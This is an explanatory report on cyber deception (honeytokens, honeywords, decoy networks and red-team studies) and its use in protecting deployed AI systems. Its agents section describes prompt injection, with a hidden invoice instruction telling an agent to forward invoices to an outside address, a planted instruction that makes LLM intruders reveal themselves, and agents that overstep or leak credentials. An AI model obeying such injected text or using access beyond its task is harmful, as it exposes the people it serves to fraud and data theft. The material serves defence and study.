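# Lessons from cyber deception for protecting deployed AI systems

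## What cyber deception is, and what a deployed AI system has to protect

Cyber deception is the practice of placing fake assets, called decoys, in a computer system where an intruder will come across them. Decoys can be fake passwords, files, user accounts, services or whole machines. Contact with a decoy may raise an alarm, use up the intruder's time or draw the intruder away from something real. Because decoys don't fix a system's real weaknesses, defenders use them alongside hardening, which means removing or closing those weaknesses, for example by patching a flaw or withdrawing an unneeded permission.

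Cyber deception goes back at least to August 1986, when an intruder broke into computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who looked after machines there, let the intruder carry on, printed out the sessions and traced the connection to Germany. In *Stalking the Wily Hacker*, Stoll recounts that the trace took nearly a year. He planted invented documents about a missile-defence network to keep the intruder connected long enough to trace the call. In January 1991 another intruder tried to get the password file of a machine at AT&T Bell Laboratories. In *An Evening with Berferd*, Cheswick describes sending one and then watching the intruder for months inside a walled-off part of a computer. Stoll and Cheswick both improvised, but ready-made software followed when Cohen (1998), in *The Deception ToolKit*, announced a free program that makes a machine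 look full of security holes and logs what visitors try on it. A year later Lance Spitzner founded the Honeynet Project, a volunteer group that put whole networks of decoy machines online and published what attackers did there.

### The techniques in one small office

Suppose an engineering firm with twenty staff has a file server, a payroll database, a laptop for each employee and an account with a cloud provider. An outsider gets the receptionist's password and logs in, and the login looks normal. The firm could have prepared for this intruder in several ways.

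- A honeytoken, or canary, is a decoy that is data. The office manager saves a text file of cloud keys in the finance folder. The keys open nothing, but the cloud provider records any attempt to use them and the firm gets a message.
- A honeypot is a decoy that is a whole machine or service. A spare computer with the name "backup-02" looks like a backup server, holds invented files and records everything a visitor does.
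- A breadcrumb is a planted hint that leads to a decoy. The receptionist's laptop has a saved connection to backup-02, which the receptionist has never used.
- A tarpit is a service that answers slowly or endlessly. The login service on backup-02 sends its greeting one character every ten seconds, so a scanning program that waits for the whole greeting gets stuck.
- A deception grid is many decoys and breadcrumbs, spread through the network and managed from one place. The firm would have fake keys on every laptop and a fake machine beside each real server, with one console to collect the alarms.

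A tripwire is a decoy connected to an alarm, so the file of cloud keys is a tripwire only while someone receives the alerts.

Official definitions of decoys vary, which matters when comparing studies. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sorts decoys by purpose. In its definitions, reproduced in ITPro's *The NCSC wants to know how your business is using honeypots*, a tripwire is meant to detect an intruder and a honeypot is meant to let defenders observe one. Under that scheme, backup-02 could be either. *Key Terms* (2022), a glossary from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, defines a honeytoken more narrowly, as false information that helps defenders work out what a thief took and how it leaked. Sorting by form, as in the list above, lets anyone identify the kind of decoy a study used without knowing its owner's purpose.

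### Why a touch on a decoy means something

All of these devices rest on the no-legitimate-use premise that nobody with honest business touches a decoy, so any touch is suspicious. FDD (2021), a Washington think tank, illustrates this with two user accounts. Smith is a real employee, and an alert about odd activity on Smith's account is one of dozens that day, so somebody has to decide whether to look into it. Jones does not exist, so any activity on Jones's account can start a response at once.

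Some arithmetic shows how large the difference can be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the office network logs 100,000 events a day and that 10 of them are the intruder's. A detection program that searches ordinary traffic catches 90 per cent of hostile events and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of honest ones. The share of alarms that are real is

p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

where p is the share of events that are hostile, d the rate at which the program catches them and f the rate at which it flags honest events. The program raises 9 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so roughly one alarm in twelve is real. On a day with no intruder all hundred are false. Making the program better at catching attacks hardly helps, because the false alarms come from the sheer mass of honest events. A decoy avoids that mass. If a curious employee opens the file of keys once in three months, the firm has one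 false alarm a quarter, against about 9,000 from the program.

The advantage of decoys is that they raise few false alarms, but they can still miss intruders. An intruder who goes straight to the payroll database never meets the decoy, so a silent decoy doesn't show that nobody is there. MITRE's *A Practical Guide to Adversary Engagement* (2022) warns that a decoy may take a long time to raise its first alarm, and that defenders should judge it by the quality of its alarms rather than their number.

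FDD treats any activity on the decoy account as proof of a breach, which seems too strong. Employees may open decoys out of curiosity, and backup programs, virus scanners and search indexers open every file they can reach, including decoys, unless someone makes exceptions for them. MITRE recommends talking to any employee who sets off a tripwire, whether or not the employee is malicious.

That conversation matters more when the suspect is an insider, someone who misuses access the firm granted. In MITRE's worked example, a company worried about its research fills shared folders with fake test results and puts them where someone poking around would look, such as the chief executive's private document site. Anyone in the company can open them, but no one has a reason to. Insiders are also harder to fool because they know what the real systems look like, so MITRE advises much more realism for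 them than for outsiders.

### Four effects and how to measure them

Vendors and officials credit decoys with several benefits, and evidence for one often doesn't support another. The last column of the table lists the closest goal for each benefit in MITRE Engage, a planning framework for defenders.

| Effect | What happens to the attacker | What would show it | Engage goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | The defender learns of the intrusion | Share of intrusions that set off a decoy; time from entry to alarm; false alarms per month | Expose |
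| Delay | Reaching a real asset takes longer | Hours, commands or money spent before reaching a real asset, with decoys and without | Affect |
| Divert | Effort goes to a false target | Share of attackers who reach a real asset, with decoys and without; share of their actions spent on decoys | Affect |
| Deter | The attacker gives up or never begins | Share who stop or stay away, among attackers who know of decoys and among those who do not | Affect |

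A researcher measuring detection needs to know of intrusions from some other source, because an intruder who missed every decoy will not appear in the decoys' logs. Firms usually hire a red team, specialists who attack with permission, to provide these intrusions. Measuring delay, diversion or deterrence also requires a comparison with similar attackers on the same network without the decoys. A high count of touches on backup-02 is weak evidence of diversion if the same people went on to empty the payroll database. Deterrence is the hardest to observe, because an attacker who considers the firm and picks another victim leaves nothing to count.

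An anecdote in Tracebit's *CISA's new decoy guidance* shows how easily the effects can be confused. Tracebit sells decoys, and one of its customers, Cresta, told a red team before a planned test that decoys were in place. Cresta reported that the team then doubled the length of its engagement. That is consistent with delay, but it was one team, with no uninformed team for comparison, and a team hired to attack can hardly show whether a criminal would have gone elsewhere.

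In practice, a deception can also have one of these effects without the others. A tarpit can hold a scanning program for hours without anyone at the firm knowing, and a fake cloud key can raise an alarm within seconds while barely slowing the intruder. Detection is the best established use. Dickinson's *Implementer's Guide to Deception Technologies* (2020) calls it the technology's main purpose and most mature benefit. Three decoy vendors sponsored the guide, but they presumably had no reason to want detection rated above the other benefits.

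### MITRE Engage and the CISA guidance

Engage has three goals for action against an intruder. Expose means using decoys to reveal that someone is there. A fake password counts only when combined with monitoring that detects its use, and MITRE doesn't count ordinary log-reading because it regards that as standard good practice. Affect means making the attacker's work harder or what they get less valuable, for example by slowing a connection while files are leaving or by planting documents that contradict one another. MITRE limits all of this to the defender's own network and rules out hacking back. Elicit means drawing an attacker into a controlled environment to study their tools and methods. Nine such operations gave MITRE an average of about 40 new items each, such as malicious files and signatures for recognising them. Elicit has no row in the table because it produces knowledge about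 attackers, which protects the firm only if someone acts on it.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) built its first detailed guidance on decoys, the 22-page *Using Cyber Decoys to Strengthen Detection and Response*, around these goals. Published on 16 September 2026, it addresses the engineering firm's problem, that intruders look much like staff when they use valid passwords and the tools already on the machine, which specialists call living off the land. CISA assumes that some of these intruders will get in. The guidance covers decoys inside an organisation's own network, not honeypots that face the internet, according to *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure to Plant Decoys Inside Networks* (Mascellino, 2026). It presents decoys as an addition to Zero Trust, the design rule that no user or device is trusted by default and every request must be checked. *Learning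 Cyber Decoy Strategies* (gHale, 2026) says one reason to use decoys is that they test whether Zero Trust is working by revealing activity that should not be there.

CISA's advice comes down to three actions: put tripwires in the areas of highest value, plan them against known attack methods, and keep testing them with imitation attacks. For the planning it recommends Engage together with ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of techniques that real attackers have used. It rates honeytokens low in complexity and honeypots medium to high, and suggests that beginners start with honeytokens. The examples that Zorz (2026), in *CISA wants critical infrastructure orgs and smaller security teams to start using*, cyber decoys, picks out are modest ones:

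- fake administrator credentials that no one should ever use
- decoy folders on executives' desktops
- a spreadsheet with the name "Project_Metrics.xlsx" on a monitored shared drive
- an alert when PowerShell, a Windows command tool, runs on the computer of someone who has no need for it.

The last of these involves no fake asset at all, only the same premise applied to a real tool.

By CISA's criteria, a good tripwire reflects how attackers really behave, is distinguishable from normal activity, triggers an event that existing monitoring can detect, and has a response procedure. Organisations can build such tripwires from security software they already own. Attackers must not be able to use a decoy to reach real systems, so the fake administrator account in the engineering firm should have no rights. Honeypots need more care, and the American federal catalogue of security controls, as reproduced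 in Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *SC-26*, calls for isolation so that malicious code on a decoy cannot spread. CISA leaves Elicit until an organisation has isolated machines, mature logging and skilled staff.

None of this is compulsory, and Zeltser (2026), in *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?*, has not seen major security frameworks, contracts or insurance policies mandate decoys either. Starks (2026) reports in *CISA promotes a fresh way to deter cyberattackers* that the guidance grew out of discussions with CISA's threat hunters and penetration testers, so its claim that decoys are cheap and precise rests at least partly on practitioners' judgement. Mascellino notes that its practical material covers Expose. It is therefore a guide to detection and does not provide evidence that decoys delay, divert or deter attackers.

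### Agents, AI attackers and prompt injection

An AI agent is a language model that acts in steps. A program gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a command line, a browser or an email account. The model writes a request to use one of them. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next request. This repeats until the task is finished or someone stops it.

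An AI attacker is an agent that someone has directed to break into systems. Zeltser cites a campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which AI did most of the work and at its peak made thousands of requests, often several per second. Delays slow such an attacker and also cost its operator money, because every step uses tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge.

Prompt injection works by placing instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email. This material and the user's instructions both reach the model as text, and the model has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. Suppose the engineering firm has an agent that handles invoices. A fraudster sends an invoice that contains, in white text on a white background, an instruction to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. A person would not see the instruction, but the agent can read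 it and may forward the invoices.

Defenders can use the same trick. Researchers at Sysdig, a security company, put a file in a vulnerable system with an instruction for any language model reading it to repeat a hidden marker. Sysdig's Crystal Morin told Mascellino that every AI-driven intruder they tracked did so, while a human intruder opened the file twice, recognised the bait and moved on. The web page that carries gHale's summary has a cruder trap in its footer, a link with a warning that the site bans anyone who follows it. The link exposes programs that follow every link, since a person who reads the warning will leave it alone.

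### What there is to protect

Suppose the engineering firm starts selling its clients an assistant that answers questions about building regulations. It takes an open-weight model, trains it further on its own project records and runs the result on rented servers. The firm now has at least four kinds of thing to protect, and the no-legitimate-use premise fits some better than others.

The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model. They are stored as large files. Anyone who copies the files has the model, and the firm cannot take the copy back. Few people or programs have reason to read these files: the servers that load the model, a backup job, and perhaps two engineers. No person or program would have a legitimate reason to read a fake set of weights in a neighbouring folder, so the premise looks strong here.

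Besides the weights, a deployed AI system includes the servers that run the model and the pipelines, which are the chains of programs that collect training data, train the model, test it and copy it into service. An intruder who breaks into these might steal client records or passwords, or alter the training data so that the next version of the assistant misbehaves. Most of this is ordinary computing, so the example of the file server and backup-02 applies fairly well.

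Agents are a less familiar case. The invoice agent holds a login for the mail system and can read the finance folder, so an outsider who steers it by prompt injection can use both without stealing a password. The agent may also overstep on its own. Microsoft's Hayete Gallot, whom Zeltser quotes, describes such agents as overprivileged insiders that "may not behave as intended". Decoys could catch either problem, but an honest agent reads much more thoroughly than an honest employee. If asked to tidy the finance folder, it will open every file there, including the fake cloud keys, and set off any alarm triggered by opening them. An alarm triggered by trying the keys should cause fewer false alarms.

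Clients and attackers can both type questions into the public interface. Attackers may want answers that the firm has told the model to withhold, the hidden instructions that govern the assistant, or enough answers to train an imitation of it, a process called distillation. The firm has invited everyone to use this interface, and almost any question could come from a client with an honest reason for asking. The firm has no object here that only an attacker would touch, so it has to judge people by what they ask and how often. This brings back the false alarms that decoys avoided on the office network.

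## Honeytokens: fake credentials and files that raise an alarm

The engineering firm's office manager can get a fake cloud key within minutes from canarytokens.org, a free website run by the decoy vendor Thinkst. Thinkst's *Canarytokens' new member* (2017) explains how the site makes one for Amazon Web Services (AWS).

1. The manager enters an email address and a reminder of where the key will go, such as "finance folder". A program at Thinkst creates a new AWS user with no permissions and gets a key for it. The key comes from AWS itself, so it has the right form. The user sits in Thinkst's own AWS account, so the key opens nothing that belongs to the firm.
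2. The manager saves the key in the finance folder, in a file with the name "credentials", as AWS customers usually do.
3. The intruder finds the file and tries the key to learn what it opens. AWS refuses almost every request.
4. CloudTrail, the AWS log of requests, records the key, the request, the network address it came from and the software that sent it.
5. A filter picks out the log entry, and a second program emails these details to the manager together with the reminder. Thinkst's *AWS API Keys Canarytoken* puts the delay at 2 to 30 minutes, because the alert first passes through Amazon's logging system.

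The request that AWS doesn't refuse is get-caller-identity, which returns the identity a key belongs to. Intruders use it to check whether a key works, and CloudTrail logs it like other requests. Atlassian, a software company that built its own system for planting AWS keys, notes that no setting can block it. Bourke and Grzelak explain in *Breach Detection at Scale with AWS Honey Tokens* that Atlassian's system also stores an owner and a location for every key, so a company with thousands of keys can tell which laptop or server leaked one.

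A few AWS requests are not logged in CloudTrail, and an intruder could use one of them to test a key without raising an alarm. Thinkst's *A “Safety Net” for AWS Canarytokens* (2022) describes a backup. At most once every four hours, AWS will produce a report showing when each key was last used. If that time is later than the key's last CloudTrail entry, Thinkst sends an alert. The alert arrives late and lacks the intruder's network address, but the defender still learns that someone has the key.

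All of this depends on the intruder trying the key. Bourke and Grzelak tested how often people do by posting keys on public websites every half hour for about a week. On a site for sharing code, strangers used 82 per cent of the keys, each about 30 minutes after posting. On a site for sharing snippets of text, they used 9 per cent, after 12 to 48 hours. Most of these people were looking for easy targets and gave up after one or two requests, so the figures are weak evidence of whether a careful intruder inside a company would try a key.

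An intrusion at Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, is closer to the engineering firm's problem. In April 2025 someone exploited a badly configured automatic job on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and ran a script that exposed the credentials available to the job. Grafana Labs' *Grafana security update* (2025) credits planted keys with the alert, and its *Canary tokens* (2025) describes how they raised it. The intruder checked the stolen credentials with TruffleHog, a free program that searches for keys and tests whether they work. TruffleHog sent a get-caller-identity request with a planted key, which alerted the security team at once, and staff contained the intrusion within minutes. Some planted keys were available to the whole organisation and others to a single code repository, so the team could find the entry point. Grafana Labs believes detection would otherwise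 have taken longer, though one incident can't show how much longer.

Decoy files work in a similar way. The operating system can log each time the file is opened, or the file can contain fake passwords that raise an alarm when someone tries them. A document can also contain a unique web address that the reader's computer contacts when it opens the document. That alarm can work even after a thief has copied the document elsewhere, as long as the thief opens it on a machine with an internet connection.

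### Honeywords

A planted key protects one folder or machine. Honeywords extend the idea to every account in a password database. A well-run website stores hashes of passwords instead of the passwords themselves. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. A thief who steals the hashes can still guess millions of likely passwords, hash each one and look for matches. After a match, the thief can log in as the user, and the login looks normal.

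In *Honeywords*, Juels and Rivest (2013) proposed storing k hashes for each account, one from the real password and k − 1 from fakes, and recommended k = 20. Suppose the receptionist's password is "maple4417" and the database also holds hashes of "maple4482", "maple4405" and 17 others. When someone tries to log in, the server hashes what they typed and looks for the result in the list. If there is no match, the server treats the attempt as an ordinary wrong password. If the result matches the seventh entry, the server sends the account number and the number 7 to a separate machine, the honeychecker, which stores only the position of each user's real password. If the receptionist's is at position 7, the login goes ahead. Otherwise the honeychecker raises an alarm.

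A thief who has cracked all 20 of an account's hashes doesn't know which password is real. With k passwords per account, a random guess succeeds with probability 1/k and trips the alarm with probability (k − 1)/k, which is 95 per cent for k = 20. The chance of escaping notice falls with each further account, to 1 in 400 for two accounts. The honeychecker stores only the positions of the real passwords, so the thief has to break into both it and the machine that holds the hashes to be sure of avoiding the alarm.

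The 95 per cent holds only if the fakes are as plausible as the real password. Juels and Rivest call a method of making fakes ε-flat if the best possible attacker, when choosing to guess, picks the real password with probability ε. A perfect method has ε = 1/k, and any ε-flat method catches a guessing thief with probability at least 1 − ε. They argue that even a one in four chance of an alarm per account would reveal a thief who uses many accounts. That seems right, because ten accounts give a 94 per cent chance of at least one alarm if the chances are independent.

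An attacker's best guess is the password w with the highest ratio U(w)/G(w), where U is the probability that a user would choose w and G is the probability that the generator would produce it. Juels and Rivest's example of a giveaway is "NewtonSaid:F=ma", which a physicist might well choose but a program would almost never generate. *An Information-theoretic Security Analysis of Honeyword* (2023) explains that the problem persists because nobody has an accurate model of how people choose passwords, so fakes usually differ statistically from real ones. *When AI Defeats Password Deception!* (2024) exploits those differences by training deep-learning classifiers to rank an account's candidates by how likely each is to be real. One remedy from the 2013 paper is to make users add three random digits to their chosen password and to vary only those digits in the fakes. This method is perfectly flat,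 but users have to remember the digits.

Honest users never see their honeywords, so the premise that honeywords have no legitimate use mostly holds, apart from typing errors. But someone who knows the receptionist's real password and the method of making fakes can enter a honeyword on purpose to make it look as if the database has been stolen. If the fakes vary the last two digits and k = 20, a single guess hits a honeyword with probability 19/99, or about 19 per cent. With three digits, the probability is about 2 per cent. An attacker could easily use this to disrupt a firm that resets every password after one alarm.

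Password reuse also causes problems for any honeyword generator, as *The Impact of Exposed Passwords on Honeyword Efficacy* (2023) shows. If the fakes are unlike the real password, a thief who knows the user's password from another site can spot the real one. If the fakes resemble it, an outsider with the same knowledge can guess them and set off false breach alarms. The thief can also try all 20 candidates on another site where the user has an account, and that site will treat the honeywords as ordinary wrong passwords. Honeywords are also harder to install than a planted key. According to *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* (2025), the firm needs the second server and, on Linux, changes to the login software.

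### The chance of meeting a decoy

Suppose a system holds N items that look alike, d of them decoys, and an intruder touches m of them at random. There are C(N, m) ways to choose m items out of N, and C(N − d, m) of those choices contain no decoy. The probability of meeting at least one decoy is therefore

1 − C(N − d, m) / C(N, m)

If 10 of a firm's 100 credentials are fake and an intruder tries five at random, the chance that all five are real is 90/100 × 89/99 × 88/98 × 87/97 × 86/96, or about 0.58. The intruder therefore has about a 42 per cent chance of trying at least one fake. That chance is 10 per cent with one try and about 90 per cent with 20. If the firm adds ten more fakes to the same 90 real credentials, the chance with five tries rises to 64 per cent. The same formula would apply to decoy files, including model files, placed among real ones.

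The formula assumes that the intruder can't tell decoys from real items and has no preference among them. Real intruders choose what to touch, like the one who goes straight to the payroll database. An intruder who can recognise the decoys faces no risk from them, however many there are. An attractive decoy gets more than its share of touches. The formula also fixes m in advance, but an intruder will usually stop on finding something that works, so m stays small when most credentials are real and powerful.

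It also assumes that every touch raises an alarm. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026), which deals with AI agents that leak credentials, considers a single random pick and separates the probability of touching a decoy from the probability that the monitor notices the touch. Planting more decoys raises only the first. If the monitor misses one touch in ten, the 10 per cent risk of raising an alarm on a single try drops to 9 per cent.

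### How often an alarm is right

Axelsson argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is what limits a detector's usefulness, as the office network's false alarms illustrated. The table compares a detector with honeytokens over a million sessions, of which one in 10,000 is an attack. The detector catches 99 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest sessions. The honeytokens catch 42 per cent of attacks, and one honest session in a million touches them.

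| | Attacks caught, of 100 | Honest sessions flagged, of 999,900 | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 99 | 9,999 | about 1% |
| Honeytokens | 42 | 1 | about 98% |
| Honeytokens, if one honest session in 10,000 touches one | 42 | 100 | about 30% |

A security team can investigate 43 alarms but would soon stop reading 10,098. The honeytokens still miss 58 attacks, so the firm gains most by running both and investigating the honeytoken alarms first.

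The last row of the table shows how much depends on the assumed one-in-a-million figure. Ordinary security work can make that assumption false. Thinkst's *Why am I seeing this note?* warns customers that TruffleHog, which companies also run on their own systems to find stray passwords, sets off alerts by testing the fake keys it finds. At Grafana Labs, a few employees set off tokens while looking around before the company announced them, and an honest AI agent that tries the keys it finds would do the same. Announcing the tokens reduces such accidents but also warns any insider who means harm.

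### A web application with traps

Han, Kheir and Balzarotti (2017), in *Evaluation of Deception-Based Web Attacks Detection*, measured false alarms and missed attackers in two separate experiments. They placed a program between a web application and its visitors. It added traps to outgoing pages, such as fake cookies, hidden form fields, made-up addresses in configuration files and login details visible only in the page's source code. The program removed the traps from incoming requests before they reached the application, so legitimate use was unaffected.

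The researchers tested for false alarms on a company's working document-sharing system. Over seven months, 258 employees logged in and none set off a trap. The only alerts came from an outside address that was scanning the site and had already been reported for abuse. This is good evidence that such traps don't get in the way of ordinary users, but it can't confirm a false-alarm rate of one in a million. At 95 per cent confidence, the share of users who would cause a false alarm in seven months could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent. Confirming one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million honest sessions without an alarm.

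Missed attackers are much harder to count, as Han and colleagues stress. To observe attackers, they used an eight-hour contest in which 150 security students and professionals looked for 15 weaknesses planted in an online shop alongside 12 traps.

- 84 participants (56 per cent) set off at least one trap.
- 25 participants found at least one real weakness, and 16 of these (64 per cent) also set off a trap.
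- 14 of the 16 set off the trap before finding their first weakness.
- The other 9 successful attackers (36 per cent) touched no trap at all.

The 25 who succeeded matter most for defence, but they are so few that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45 to 80 per cent, not just the 64 per cent observed. Real intruders might trip fewer traps, since contestants have no reason to be stealthy. However, the contest's organisers had asked for little interference with the game, and Han and colleagues kept traps off the order and payment pages, where many of the real weaknesses were. Traps there might have caught some of the nine who were missed.

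Trap placement made a large difference. Two traps on the user agreement page, which every visitor sees near the start, caught 56 people, while five traps in configuration files caught 14. Some participants also ran automated attack tools against weaknesses that didn't exist. Han and colleagues take this as a sign that fake weaknesses slow attackers down, but they had no comparison group without traps, so they couldn't measure the delay.

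### Which traps tempt people

A contest like this takes a lot of work to test a dozen traps. *Honeyquest* (Kahlhofer, Achleitner and colleagues, 2024) tested 25 types of trap with a questionnaire. Its 47 participants (35 security professionals and 12 contest players) looked at what an intruder would see, such as a list of files or a web server's reply. They marked which lines they would attack and which they would avoid because they suspected a trap. *Rouxii* (2026) later used the same approach with an AI attacker.

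Participants fell for the trap in 37 per cent of answers and recognised it in 15 per cent. They also suspected a trap in 9 per cent of answers about harmless material, so part of the 15 per cent was probably general suspicion. Real weaknesses tempted them somewhat more often than traps did, in 44 per cent of answers.

Bait worked best when it was noticeable but not obvious. Participants marked a file named "passwords.txt" for attack in 46 per cent of answers, but as a trap in 49 per cent. Names that contained "backup" or "config" aroused less suspicion. Participants mostly overlooked subtle traps, such as a fake address for log messages, marking them for attack in at most 14 per cent of answers and as traps in at most 3 per cent. They marked one harmless file, ".bash_history", which records typed commands, for attack 151 times and never as a trap, which makes it a promising model for a decoy.

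Kahlhofer and colleagues also tested whether traps divert attention from real weaknesses. They showed participants the same real weakness with and without a trap beside it, in 216 pairs of answers. Participants marked the real weakness 87 times without the trap and 68 times with it, a drop of 22 per cent. Only two of the five traps in this test, a fake developer token and a fake server address, had a statistically significant effect on their own. This is evidence that a trap can draw attention away from a weakness on the same screen, but much weaker evidence that it would divert an intruder who has a whole night to come back and try the real weakness.

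The participants knew that there were traps, risked nothing by marking a line and took a median of 19 seconds per answer. Some said afterwards that they thought it better to mark too much than too little. An earlier field study put decoy files on public file-sharing services and counted download attempts. For three of its file names, the rates were 22, 9 and 5 per cent in the field study and 51, 43 and 17 per cent in Honeyquest. The order is the same, but each Honeyquest rate is more than twice the field rate, so the questionnaire looks useful for choosing between traps and poor at predicting how many intruders a trap will catch.

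### Where honeytokens break

Honeytokens can miss intruders who have no need to touch them. Han and colleagues point out that a script written for one known weakness sends only the request it needs, and some AI attackers also pass bait by. A human intruder with a working credential for everything they want likewise has little reason to test others. Grafana Labs met this problem a year after its success. On 11 May 2026 a tampered software package ran on its build machines and leaked credentials. The company noticed the leak and replaced the credentials, but Grafana Labs (2026) admits that it missed one. According to Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), an intruder with the missed credential began copying the company's code repositories on 14 May, and the security team learned of it about 43 hours later from a ransom demand. The review's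 timeline lists no alert from a planted key, although the company had said in 2025 that it was expanding its use of such keys.

Recognition is a more general threat, since one discovery can help intruders avoid every token of the same type. In 2017 Thinkst assumed that an intruder had to use a key to learn whose it was. Other researchers later worked out how to read the AWS account number from the key's identifier, which isn't secret. Ayrey (2024) reports in *TruffleHog Now Detects AWS Canaries without setting them off* that a sample of about 500 free Thinkst keys came from only about half a dozen accounts. TruffleHog now checks each key's account number against a list of such accounts. The check sends nothing to AWS, so there is nothing to log and Thinkst's four-hourly report can't detect it.

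This method did not identify Thinkst's paid and self-hosted keys. Grafana Labs had moved to the paid service by April 2025, when one of its keys raised the alert. TruffleHog would have recognised a free key without testing it, so there would have been no alert. The office manager's free key therefore catches only intruders who don't check whether it is a honeytoken before using it.

Researchers had already begun studying how to recognize honeytokens. *Towards systematic honeytoken fingerprinting* describes itself as the first paper on fingerprinting methods specific to honeytokens, and Msaad, Srinivasa and colleagues (2023) followed with stealthier methods in *Honeysweeper*. Home-made tokens can be recognized too. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* notes that fakes made from a template can stand out by their prefix, length, checksum or degree of randomness. It instead generates fakes from the character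 patterns of real credentials, which makes them harder to filter out, but it doesn't prove that an attacker can't tell them from real ones.

Even a convincing honeytoken can fail if it is in the wrong place. For *What happens when you accidentally leak your AWS API keys?*, Pack (2024) put one fake key in the source code of a shop's website and another on GitHub. The first was tested once, after three days. The second set off so many alerts, starting within minutes and nearly all from one company, that Pack switched them off. Grafana Labs advises caution with public code because automatic scanners find the keys there and set off so many alerts that any important one is hard to notice. Inside a network, the risk is instead that nobody looks where the token is. Planting more tokens helps only up to a point. Han and colleagues warn that too many traps can reveal to an attacker that traps are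 in use.

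## Decoy machines and deception grids: experiments with human attackers

An intruder who has taken over the receptionist's laptop still has to find out what else is on the engineering firm's network. The quickest way is to scan it with a program that sends packets (small units of data) to every address and records which ones reply. A deception grid replies from addresses that no real machine uses. Anyone who scans the whole network will get replies from the grid, whereas an intruder has to open the right file to find a honeytoken.

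### How a grid works

Suppose the firm has 22 real machines (20 laptops, the file server and the payroll database) and adds 22 decoys. Most would be low-interaction decoys, which answer scans and do almost nothing else. *The Tularosa Study*, by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, describes typical ones as lightweight virtual machines that give nearly the same replies to a scan as real Windows and Linux computers. Nothing real runs behind the replies, so all login attempts fail, and the decoy system logs each one.

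One or two of the 22 could be high-interaction decoys, which an intruder can break into. The fake backup server, backup-02, would be one if it had a working operating system.

Breadcrumbs lead attackers from one decoy to the next. Cymmetria, a vendor of deception products, describes a test in which a red team broke into a decoy that looked like a personnel database and found a login for another database on a second decoy. Then the decoys lost contact with the server that managed them. The red team's leader, who knew about the decoys, came over to ask why the alert screen showed nothing. A grid therefore needs to raise an alarm when a decoy stops reporting, as well as when someone touches one.

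The management server also sorts the alerts. In the Tularosa system, any packet sent to a decoy raised a "touch" alert. Contact with several decoys in quick succession raised a "scan" alert, a burst of packets to one decoy raised a "probe" alert, and a login attempt raised a separate alert. Touch alerts are by far the most common and the least informative about what the intruder is doing. Testers in the Tularosa Study each set off an average of more than 10,000 in a single day, so a usable console has to group them by the machine they came from.

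Low-interaction and high-interaction decoys differ most in upkeep. *An Empirical Assessment of the Effectiveness of Deception for Cyber Defense* (Ferguson-Walter, 2020) explains that a honeypot meant to hold an intruder's interest needs detailed documents and signs of user activity, which staff have to create and update by hand. Low-interaction decoys need none of this, because they raise the alarm before the intruder finds out that they are empty. They mainly need settings that match the machines around them. According to *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022), high-interaction honeypots take too much effort for many networks, and nobody has worked out when the extra realism is worth it. Free decoy software exists, but it leaves more of the development and maintenance to the defender.

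A grid can also hide which operating systems the firm uses. If all 22 real machines run Windows, the decoys can include Linux servers, and the intruder may prepare attacks on Linux systems the firm doesn't use. An intruder who skips the scan and attacks three of the 44 machines at random has an 88 per cent chance of hitting at least one decoy, by the same formula as for honeytokens.

### One red team, four visits

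*Friend or Faux*, by Ferguson-Walter, LaFon and Shade of the US National Security Agency (NSA), reports pilot studies of low-interaction decoys. An experienced red team of three visited a working research network four times, about six months apart. The researchers asked the team to map the network, find anything of interest and copy it off the network, while thinking aloud. Ferguson-Walter describes each visit.

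On the first visit, the team didn't know about the decoys. Decoys made up 19 per cent of the machines on that part of the network, but the team launched 83 per cent of its exploits (attacks on a specific weakness) against them. The average decoy received about 20 times as many exploits as the average real machine. The attacks all failed, and the team blamed its own typing or its tools instead of suspecting the machines.

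Before the second visit, the researchers told the team that the network contained decoys and that the team had fallen for them. The team became more cautious but no better at telling decoys from real machines. It avoided computers running Windows XP, the old system it had attacked most on the first visit, and concentrated on Windows 7. Both groups included real machines as well as decoys, so the warning somewhat reduced attacks on real Windows XP machines and may have increased attacks on real Windows 7 machines.

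On the third visit, the researchers told the team that there were decoys when there were none. The team spent a lot of time looking for them, confidently labelled some real machines as fake and never worked out that every machine was real.

For the fourth visit, the researchers gave the team the decoy product's user guide and marketing material. The team still found the decoys harder to spot than it had expected, but it now knew what triggered an alert. It avoided detection by switching to slower, older methods and sending no packets, so the grid still slowed the team down.

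The experiment had one team and no comparison group, and the team learned from each visit, so the differences between visits are only suggestive. The 83 per cent figure is more reliable because the team knew nothing at that point, but it partly reflects how the researchers set up the decoys. The team targeted whatever looked weakest, so a network with more weak machines of its own would probably have had more of them compromised.

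### The Tularosa Study

The researchers designed a much larger experiment to fix these problems. They hired 139 professional testers through American companies and gave each one a separate copy of the same simulated office network. The testers averaged eight years' experience in computer security. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) analysed results from 123 of them in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*. They excluded 15 for a late start or data collection problems, and one for not meeting the entry requirements.

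Every copy of the network had 25 real Windows machines and 25 real Linux machines. For about half of the testers, the researchers added 50 low-interaction decoys, split evenly between Windows and Linux. They also told about half of the testers, "There may be deception on the network." The four groups covered every combination of decoys and warning, so some testers received a true warning and others a false one.

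The testers played a skilled group that already had a foothold in the network. The researchers told them to gather as much information as they could in a day without spoiling later operations. Each tester worked alone on a laptop with more than 600 security tools. The researchers recorded keystrokes, screens and network traffic, and asked for written reports. They did not name a particular file to steal because they wanted to see what the testers thought was valuable. Ferguson-Walter later regretted leaving the task so open because it made success hard to score.

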